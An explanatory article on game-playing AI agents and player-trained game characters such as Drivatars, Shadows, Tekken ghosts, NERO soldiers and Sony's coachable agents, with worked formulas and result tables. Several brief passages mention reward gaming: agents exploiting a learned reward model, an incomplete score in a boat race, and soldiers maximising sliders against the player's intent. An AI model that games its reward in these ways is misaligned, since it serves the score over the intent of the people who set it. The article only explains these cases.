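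The games score on different scales, so one with large scores could dominate the training. The team prevented this by rescaling the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected:

rescaled advantage = (advantage − average for that game) / standard deviation for that game

Suppose one action is 50 points better than average in a driving game where the standard deviation is 100, and another is 0.5 points better than average in an aiming game where the standard deviation is 1. Both get a rescaled advantage of 0.5, so they have equal influence.

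Ouyang and colleagues tested the agent on 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each. The table gives success rates for the smaller version.

| Training | Combat tasks | Harvesting tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After demonstrations | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After practice | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |

About 95% of the gain from practice was in combat, and five of the sixteen practice games are about combat. The agents therefore learned skills in practice that carried over to Minecraft fights, but their harvesting improved only a little.

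The demonstrations made the practice far more effective, although they seem almost useless in this table. In a separate comparison over 100 rounds in Minecraft, the agent that had learned from demonstrations improved from 18% to 52%, while one that went straight to practice improved only from 13% to 17%. As in Bleeding Edge, reinforcement learning could strengthen only what the agent already did at least occasionally.

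Results outside Minecraft were mixed. On ten maps based on the shooter Doom, the smaller agent's average score rose from 0.44 after demonstrations to 0.69 after practice, but its score for fighting on the move fell from 0.53 to 0.30, lower than the original model's. On 170 tasks in browser games, its success rate rose only from 13.1% to 15.9%. The evidence from a commercial game, Watch Dogs 2, is one sequence in which the agent walks to a car, gets in and drives off.

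In the Minecraft test, NitroGen succeeded in 0% of attempts and P2P in 0.3%. NitroGen cannot follow written instructions, so it had no information about which task to do.

### Programs in place of players

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team at Roblox and Pennsylvania State University, trained a game agent on demonstrations from programs instead of human players. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, they had an AI coding agent write small games and, for each one, a program called a scripted teacher that plays it. The teacher reads the exact positions of targets, enemies and walls from the game's internal data and calculates what to do. The student, a network called Script2Play, learns by cloning to choose the same keyboard and mouse actions from the screen image and a written instruction.

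Another program checks whether the teacher completed the instruction, and only successful runs become demonstrations. Each game must pass five tests before the team uses it:

- The code has to run, and paired tasks have to use the same scene.
- The teacher has to succeed at least 95% of the time in a simplified version of the game.
- An agent that stands still, holds "forward" or presses random keys has to fail nearly every time.
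- The teacher's success rate in the real game engine has to be within five percentage points of its rate in the simplified version.
- The recorded images have to change during play and not be blank.

The third test also checks that the instruction matters. In one pair of tasks, the scene contains red and blue targets, and the student has to shoot all those of the colour named in the instruction. A teacher that shoots the blue targets must fail the red task. Without this test, the student might learn to ignore the instruction and shoot whatever it sees.

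The final dataset has 123.4 hours of recordings from 41 Roblox games and 26.9 hours from Minecraft. After training on it, Script2Play succeeded at 69.6% of a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 64.5% for the best version of Game-TARS, which was trained on about 22,000 hours of play. These figures compare whole systems with different starting models, so the difference cannot be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose commercial model, reached 82.7%.

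Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They trained two copies of the same model on about 8.7 hours of Minecraft each, one on human play and the other on scripted play, with the same tasks and settings. On 136 tasks that neither had trained on, the copy trained on scripted play led by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points throughout training. A third copy, trained on 40.4 hours of human play, outperformed the script-trained copy only on tasks in menus, such as crafting.

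The scripted data was more useful per hour, but this does not show that scripted play is better training data than human play in general. The human clips came from VPT's recordings, whose players were not following these instructions, so the team had to match instructions to the clips afterwards. The scripted runs were made for the tasks and checked for success. Recordings of people asked to do the same tasks, with failed attempts removed, might have been as useful.

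Unlike a human player, a scripted teacher can read an enemy's position from the game's data and walk straight towards an enemy behind a wall. The student's image shows only the wall, so the student cannot learn from it why the teacher went that way. A person has to search for the enemy, and a recording shows how. This may partly explain why Script2Play scored only 4.1 on a Doom map that requires searching for enemies and supplies, against 10.0 for Game-TARS. Liu and colleagues point out that their agent acts on a single image and cannot remember where it has already looked.

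### When one skill damages another

Training an agent on more games does not always improve its play in a given game. Liu and colleagues trained separate agents on different combinations of shooting, obstacle-course and dodging games, then tested them in three new games. Agents that had not trained on shooting scored zero in the new shooting game. In a game about surviving on a platform, an agent trained only on dodging scored 0.74, but adding obstacle courses reduced this to 0.43 because the agent had learned to keep running forward and fell off sooner. Adding shooting instead did not cause a similar drop, although it reduced the share of dodging data by the same amount.

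Lumine 2, which a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University announced on 2 December 2026, had a similar problem. According to AUTOMATON Japan's *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, the team measured close combat, shooting, menu use, navigation and driving in games that included Counter-Strike 2 and Forza Horizon 5. The first stage of training improved all five skills. Additional training then clearly improved most tasks but lowered the shooting score.

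The agent keeps up to 24 seconds of images and up to 15 notes about its earlier actions and thoughts, a much longer memory than NitroGen's or Script2Play's. AUTOMATON Japan also reports that the agent can finish Cyberpunk 2077 within 24 hours, but that its performance varies between games and it can be rather clumsy.

The studio miHoYo, which makes Honkai: Star Rail, presented its own agent, Gamer, in November 2026. In *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, Sada (2026) reports that Gamer receives five screen images a second and controls the keyboard and mouse without access to the game's internal data. Videos show it following quests, winning fights and solving puzzles in Honkai: Star Rail, and completing five mini-games, but they don't show how often it fails. Lumine had already completed the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without training on it.

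### What takes the place of people's preferences

The table shows what each system learns from besides ordinary demonstrations.

| System | Demonstrations | Further training signal |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours from public videos | None |
| P2P | Over 8,300 hours with recorded inputs | A small share of human corrections |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours, some with spoken thoughts | The agent's own outputs, after filtering |
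| SIMA 2 | Play paired with written reasoning | Automatic checks and self-generated practice |
| Player-1 | 16 hours from 172 games | Scores in sixteen programmed games |
| Script2Play | 150 hours played by programs | None, but programmed checks select the demonstrations |

NitroGen, P2P, Player-1 and Script2Play do not use people's pairwise preferences in training. The overview of Game-TARS's later training does not include them, and neither do the descriptions of SIMA 2 by Malyshau and by Ouyang and colleagues. It is unclear from the press accounts of Gamer and Lumine 2 whether those agents were trained on such preferences. People judged NitroGen's attempts, but only to measure its success rate, much as the BASALT judges ranked finished agents.

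Other AI models help prepare some of the demonstrations, but in Player-1 they do not judge the agent's play. Gemini wrote the instructions and explanations, and ordinary programs calculated every reward. Ouyang and colleagues present the programmed rewards as an advantage, because a program can score every step of thousands of episodes. Programmed rewards also avoid the errors of a learned reward model, which the Atari agents exploited.

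A programmed score can still be incomplete, as in the boat race. The tests at Roblox catch some such mistakes, such as a task that an agent can pass by holding down one key. The tests work because the tasks have clear results, like hitting every red target. BASALT's scenic waterfall task has no such clear result.

Practicing for a score can also change an agent's style unintentionally. Player-1 initially combined several inputs, such as moving and turning the camera, in 65% of its steps. After 100 rounds of practice, it did so in 93%, although combining inputs earned no reward. This probably helped it fight, but nobody compared clips to judge whether it still played like a person.

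## Released games whose characters learn from the player

The agents in the previous section learned from recordings that developers had bought, collected or generated. A character that learns from its player has much less data, and the player is playing for fun. Some games record ordinary play and build a copy of the player. Others ask the player to train a character deliberately. A third approach, so far found mainly in research, lets the player choose between behaviours that the program offers.

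### How the first Drivatars copied a driver

Forza Motorsport, a racing game released for the Xbox in 2005, lets players train a computer driver called a Drivatar to drive as they do. Ralf Herbrich, a researcher who helped develop the Drivatar, says on his page *Computer Gaming* that the same technology controls all the opponents in the game's Arcade and Career modes.

A patent by Herbrich, Tipping and Hatton (2006), *Personalized behavior of computer controlled avatars in a virtual reality environment*, sets out a method of this kind. It doesn't name Forza and it covers several variants, so the released game may differ in detail. One variant works like this:

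1. The player drives some laps. The program divides the track into segments and records the player's racing line through each one, as a series of steering angles at fixed waypoints.
2. It stores each line with a description of its segment, such as the shape of the bend and the condition of the surface. It can also mirror a right-hand bend to get an example of a left-hand one, which doubles the data.
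3. For each segment of a new track, the program picks one of the player's lines at random from every recorded segment. It then blends these lines, giving more weight to those from similar segments.
4. During the race, a controller steers the car towards the blended line.

In simplified form, the weight of a recorded segment is

weight = exp(−d / ω)

where d measures how much it differs from the new segment and ω sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose the player steered at 20° in a bend with d = 0.1 and at 30° in one with d = 0.5. If ω is 0.5, the first bend gets 69% of the total weight and the blended angle is 23.1°. If ω is 0.1, it gets 98% and the angle is 20.2°.

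The random choice in step 3 keeps some of the player's variation, including mistakes. In one of the patent's two sample laps, the car hits a wall. The inventors want such imperfections because opponents that follow an ideal line are predictable. Slides from Microsoft (2011) say the game also adds variation by preparing several racing lines before the race and switching between them as the car drives.

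This design largely avoids the compounding error of behavioural cloning. The player's data determines only the line the car follows, and a separate controller, which can react 50 or 60 times a second, brings the car back when it strays. The recordings therefore don't have to show how to recover. But blending lines that pass an obstacle on different sides may produce a line that runs straight into it, just as the squared-distance loss can average two good actions into a bad one.

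### From copying everyone to copying no one

In Forza Motorsport 5 (2013), the developer, Turn 10, moved the learning from the console to Microsoft's servers. Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2* explains that each Drivatar still learned from its owner, but the system now also learned from all players. Drivatars raced against their owners' friends, even when the owners were offline, and earned the owners credits for car upgrades.

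In Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 interview*, Turn 10's Dan Greenawalt said that if 300,000 of a million players brake suddenly to unsettle the car behind, the system learns the behavior without needing a name for it. Such pooled data could help model a player who has driven only a few races. In Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*, Greenawalt said that Turn 10 transferred millions of data points from two earlier games to Forza Motorsport 6, so players' Drivatars were racing before its release.

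In Forza Horizon 2, where cars can leave the road, the Drivatar system placed more emphasis on players' aggression and willingness to take shortcuts. The Drivatars found some cross-country shortcuts on their own. None of these accounts specifies the type of model used or the number of races needed to fit it.

Drivatars also copied players' unsafe driving, and Turn 10 stopped copying players in the 2023 Forza Motorsport. According to Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport features machine learning powered AI* (2023), only the paintwork and other customisations of a friend's car and driver now carry over. The survey *Affective Game Computing* (2023) instead describes the latest Drivatars as deep neural networks that imitate any player's driving. Wccftech's account is more reliable on this point because it reports a presentation by the game's creative director.

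Greenawalt explains in GamesRadar+'s *Forza Motorsport revolutionizes its use of machine learning* (2023) that the training now happens before release. The developers use machine learning to train a controller to handle every car, with every upgrade, in wet and dry conditions, and an optimiser to produce the lines it follows. The game has 19 lines for each combination of track, car and weather, while its predecessor had three, added by hand. On one track, the new drivers were 13 seconds faster than the old ones.

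Training opponents in advance lets the studio test them before anyone races them. It also makes a range of difficulty easier to offer, since an opponent that copies a player is only as fast as that player. Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport* reports eight difficulty levels.

In *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025), Turn 10 Studios acknowledged that the new AI drivers could collide or leave the track in traffic, because they had to abandon the line they were trained on. The studio trained them on several lines so that they could drive well side by side. It had also asked players and professional racing drivers for their opinions, which the designers used to adjust the system rather than to train a reward model.

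Forza Horizon 6, from the related studio Playground Games, drew similar complaints in May 2026. Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reports that players found the Drivatars too aggressive, and too fast at higher difficulty settings. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) announced changes to the balance the following month. Neither source says whether these Drivatars learn from players.

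### Training a Shadow in Killer Instinct

The fighting game Killer Instinct has a mode in which players build copies of themselves, called Shadows. The game's producer and designer, Derek Neal, explained how Shadows work in *Shadow Training Manual, V1.0*. Unlike Forza's later Drivatars, a Shadow learns only from matches its owner chooses to save. Players train a separate Shadow for each character they use, and the game stores data separately for each opposing character because people fight slow opponents differently from fast ones.

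A Shadow needs at least three saved matches against each of the game's ten characters, which would be 30 matches for one Shadow and 300 for a Shadow of every character. If it has fewer than three against a character, the game borrows the player's data from matches against another. The Shadow can then fight back competently, but not especially well or much like its owner.

Neal's advice to players shows how closely the Shadow depends on its examples:

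- **Outcomes:** a Shadow has to see what its owner does after each possible result of an attack. If opponents always blocked the attack in the saved matches, the Shadow won't know which combination of blows to use when it lands.
- **Frequency:** each recording of an action counts as another option. A Shadow avoids repeating the same choice, so players who want to see an action more often have to record it more often.
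- **Close matches:** an easy win is short and shows the Shadow almost nothing about defence.
- **Serious matches:** suppose a friend attacks so that the player can practise interrupting combinations. The Shadow will learn to stand still and get hit.

Neither the manual nor the launch announcement, Xbox Wire's *Fear Your Shadow in Killer Instinct*, names the model. Neal's description suggests that, like UniTeam's Minecraft agent, the program looks up what the player did in a similar situation. A trained network would usually output some action even in an unfamiliar situation, but a lookup can find no example. The developers added rules for such cases. When a new Shadow guesses how to interrupt an unfamiliar move, it succeeds 33% of the time. It guesses less as it learns its owner's responses to more moves.

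To keep fights fair, Shadows are also limited to human reaction speed. A program can react to an attack in one frame, so without this limit a Shadow could block everything. Instead, it has to guess what is coming, which leaves it open to the same tricks as a human opponent.

The player can see some of what the Shadow has learned. A screen outlines its fighting style. According to the forum discussion *Data Recordings in Shadow Lab, How does it work?*, colours mark how many matches the player has saved against each character. The player can also fight the Shadow, which shows its weaknesses more directly than the outline or colours do.

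In the forum thread *Shadow Lab and Shadow Points Questions*, one player described how an opponent who only crouched and blocked had easily beaten their Shadow, because it had no example of how to attack someone in that position. The player fought the same opponent using overhead and jumping attacks and saved the matches, and the Shadow won the next time.

This is close to DAgger, except that the player had to find the failure and recreate it. The player was proud of the result and compared it to training a Pokémon, which suggests that players can enjoy correcting a character when they can easily see it improve.

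### Ghosts in Tekken 8

In Tekken 8 (2024), AI fighters called ghosts learn while the player fights, so the player doesn't have to choose which matches to save. Dot Esports' *Tekken 8 devs think players will push game's limits with Ghost AI* reports that ghosts use the new data immediately. Players can fight their own ghost or, according to Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8*, the ghost of anyone they meet in the online lobby. Bandai Namco says that a ghost becomes more accurate the more its owner plays, but doesn't say what data the game records, what model it fits or how much play it needs. In Red Bull's *Tekken 8 making of*, the developer Ikeda says only that the idea came from an engineer on the team who was doing separate research.

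Players mainly describe the ghosts as a way to learn about themselves. The reviewer in Siliconera's *Tekken 8 Ghost AI* found that her ghost quickly copied her reluctance to block. Seeing a fault copied is useful because the player can then correct it. One fan used the feature unexpectedly, to keep the ghost of a brother who had died soon after the game came out. GamesRadar+'s *After preserving the AI ghost of a fan's late brother* (2025) reports that the game's producer, Katsuhiro Harada, helped them do so.

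Gamer Matters' *Killer Instinct's Coolest Feature Lives On In Tekken 8* argues that copying players suits fighting games better than racing games, because the aim is to hit the opponent and players can hardly misbehave. That is mostly right, although the opponent who did nothing but crouch shows that a legal style can still be tedious. The choice of opponent also matters, because a Tekken 8 player can select a particular person's ghost, whereas in Forza a friend's reckless Drivatar could appear without the player choosing it.

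### Do the copies resemble their players?

Most evidence from released games comes from developers and reviewers. In GamesRadar+'s *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?*, Microsoft's James Goddard predicts that players who fight their own Shadow, a copy that learns from how they play, will at some point make the same move as it at the same moment. Two different players who both use a common opening attack would also sometimes do this, so a better test would be to ask people who know a player to pick that player's copy from several others.

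Research on imitating racing drivers has come closer to such a test. *A Probabilistic Framework for Imitating Human Race Driver Behavior* (2020) describes ProMoD, a system that completed the track when imitating each of five expert drivers. The study compared the imitations with the drivers on measures such as lap time and steering smoothness. It also asked people to tell human driving from imitations. They found ProMoD hard to distinguish from real drivers, but not agents trained by ordinary cloning or DAgger. This result does not show that ProMoD's driving looked like that of the particular driver it was imitating.

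In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) tested whether players enjoy facing their own strategy. They built a simplified version of the turn-based game Fire Emblem Heroes, in which two teams of four fight on a six-by-eight grid. Participants first played against enemies that followed fixed rules and attacked whenever they could. The program recorded each move on the original map and three reflections of it, so each decision gave four examples. Participants then played against enemies trained on these recordings with behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and reinforcement learning.

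The trained enemies imitated the participants' defence well but not their attacks. Participants recognised their own habit of retreating, and they were more satisfied overall with the new mode than with the standard one. The game's code may partly explain the poor imitation of attacks, because when the model selected an attack that was out of range, the program could replace the chosen square with a random one within range.

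The higher satisfaction is also hard to attribute to the imitation, because the new mode had a different map and gave the enemy team the same units, weapons and starting positions as the player's. Participants may have preferred the new enemies just because they were less predictable than the rule-based ones. Training each participant's enemies on someone else's recordings, with everything else unchanged, would have shown whether participants cared that the strategy was their own.

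### Characters that the player teaches

In Black & White (2001), by the British studio Lionhead, the player is a god who raises a giant animal. The creature learns by watching what the player does and from feedback. The player strokes it to reward an action or slaps it to punish one. Its programmer, Richard Evans, used decision trees to learn what the creature should act on, such as what it should eat. A decision tree sorts examples by applying a series of tests to them, and training selects the tests that best separate good results from bad ones.

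Suppose the player has given this feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the creature ate | Kind | Size | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Animal | Large | 0.8 |
| Chicken | Animal | Small | 0.6 |
| Adult villager | Human | Large | −0.8 |
| Child | Human | Small | −1.0 |

Sorting the examples by kind gives averages of 0.7 for animals and −0.9 for humans, and each example is within 0.1 of its group's average. Sorting them by size gives averages of 0 and −0.2, and every example is 0.8 away from its group's average. The tree therefore splits on kind, and the creature will treat a sheep as food although it has never eaten one. It can learn this from four lessons because the designers have already chosen the features.

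The player can also reward the creature for eating villagers. This is a legitimate way to play Black & White, and raising an evil creature is part of the game's appeal. The creature harms villagers in the player's own game, whereas in Forza, a Drivatar that one player had taught to ram cars raced against other players.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin released NERO, a game in which players train a squad of robot soldiers, in 2005. Kenneth Stanley, Bobby Bryant and Risto Miikkulainen published its method. Each soldier has its own small neural network. The player builds a training ground and uses sliders to reward or punish behaviour such as approaching the enemy, hitting targets or avoiding fire. A soldier's fitness is the sum of its scores on these behaviours, each multiplied by its slider's setting.

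The program regularly removes one of the least fit soldiers and replaces it with an offspring of two fitter ones, whose networks it combines and slightly changes. It can't do this too often, because a new soldier needs time to show what it can do. The interval is

interval = minimum age / (number of soldiers × share too young to judge)

If soldiers must be 500 time steps old before they can be removed, and the designers accept that half of the 50 soldiers are too young at any moment, the interval between removals is 500 / (50 × 0.5) = 20 steps. The player sees the squad change gradually, with no visible break between generations.

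Setting a slider takes far less of the player's time than marking each action, as in live scoring. But the player is still writing a reward function, and the soldiers may maximize it without behaving as the player intended. Soldiers rewarded only for approaching the enemy may run straight into its fire, and the player then has to change the sliders or the training ground. Making these adjustments is the main gameplay in NERO.

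AI Arena, a more recent fighting game by ArenaX Labs, uses demonstrations instead. The player controls a fighter to show it what to do, starts a round of imitation learning, and then enters the trained fighter in matches it plays alone. Training is the player's main contribution to the contest, whereas a Shadow is mainly a stand-in for an absent player.

### Choosing between behaviours

A player can also train a character by choosing among its behaviours, without giving demonstrations or setting rewards. In 2016, Patrikk Sørensen, Jeppe Olsen and Sebastian Risi had people use this approach, called interactive evolution, to evolve neural networks that play Super Mario Bros. The program showed a set of Marios, each controlled by a different network, and the user selected the behaviour they liked. The program then made the next set by randomly changing the selected networks. Users without programming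 knowledge produced a variety of behaviours, and their Marios got about as far through the levels as ones evolved automatically to travel far.

Picking one candidate from a set implies a preference for it over each of the others, so the choice resembles a pairwise preference. But the program doesn't fit a reward model to these choices, so it can't predict the user's opinion of the next candidates, and the user has to judge every generation. A person will tire long before reaching the thousands of generations that an automatic method can run.

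In 2026, researchers at Sony removed the wait by training all the styles in advance. The agents in Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, play the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and combat in the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. Their reward has a fixed part for the task and a variable part for style:

reward = task reward + θ₁ × style reward 1 + θ₂ × style reward 2 + …

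The weights θ are also an input to the agent's network. Training covers a range of values of θ, so a user can change the style later without further training.

One style in Gran Turismo penalises tyre wear. Suppose that taking a corner fast earns a task reward of 1.0 and wears the tyres by 0.6, while taking it gently earns 0.8 and wears them by 0.1. The total rewards are:

| Weight on saving tyres | Fast | Gentle |
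|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The agent should drive gently when the weight is above 0.4. A negative weight rewards it for wearing down its tyres, and Capobianco and colleagues found that it learned to drift, sliding the car through corners.

The Horizon agent has 18 styles, such as favouring a particular weapon or using traps, and fights 19 kinds of machine. Many of the styles conflict, and giving them all random weights at once produced poor results, so the researchers mostly trained the agent with one style active at a time. They also reused each recorded moment by recalculating its reward for four other sets of weights. For example, a bow shot gets a higher reward under weights that favour the bow than under weights that favour traps.

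The designers wrote the style rewards, so the player can choose only among styles already written in code. With the Bleeding Edge agents, preferences could select a style that nobody had defined, but only if players in the recordings used it. Both Sony games are commercial products, but the agents are research projects, and the player's choice of style does not train them.

### No game trained on players' comparisons

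No released game appears to train its characters on players' pairwise comparisons, and the developers of the games above do not describe doing so. Forza's designers came closest when they asked drivers what they thought of the opponents. The Mario experiment was a research project rather than a released game.

One likely reason is that players give demonstrations just by playing, while comparing clips interrupts the game. Each reward model took about 100 comparisons even for the simple choice of a jumppad in Bleeding Edge. A studio could divide the comparisons among many players, but a character trained on everyone's answers would no longer be personal to each player, and in an online game some players might answer dishonestly to get weaker opponents.

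Agents like Sony's could reduce the number of questions, because they have already learned the styles and a player's answers would only have to determine the weights. In the cornering example, a preference for the gentle clip shows that the weight should be above 0.4. If every answer halves the remaining range, five answers narrow it to about 3% of its original width. Real answers would be less consistent, and several styles would need more questions. Capobianco and colleagues have the user set the weights directly, which is simpler when a style has an obvious name, such as saving tyres. Comparisons would be more useful for players who recognise the opponent they want but cannot describe it.
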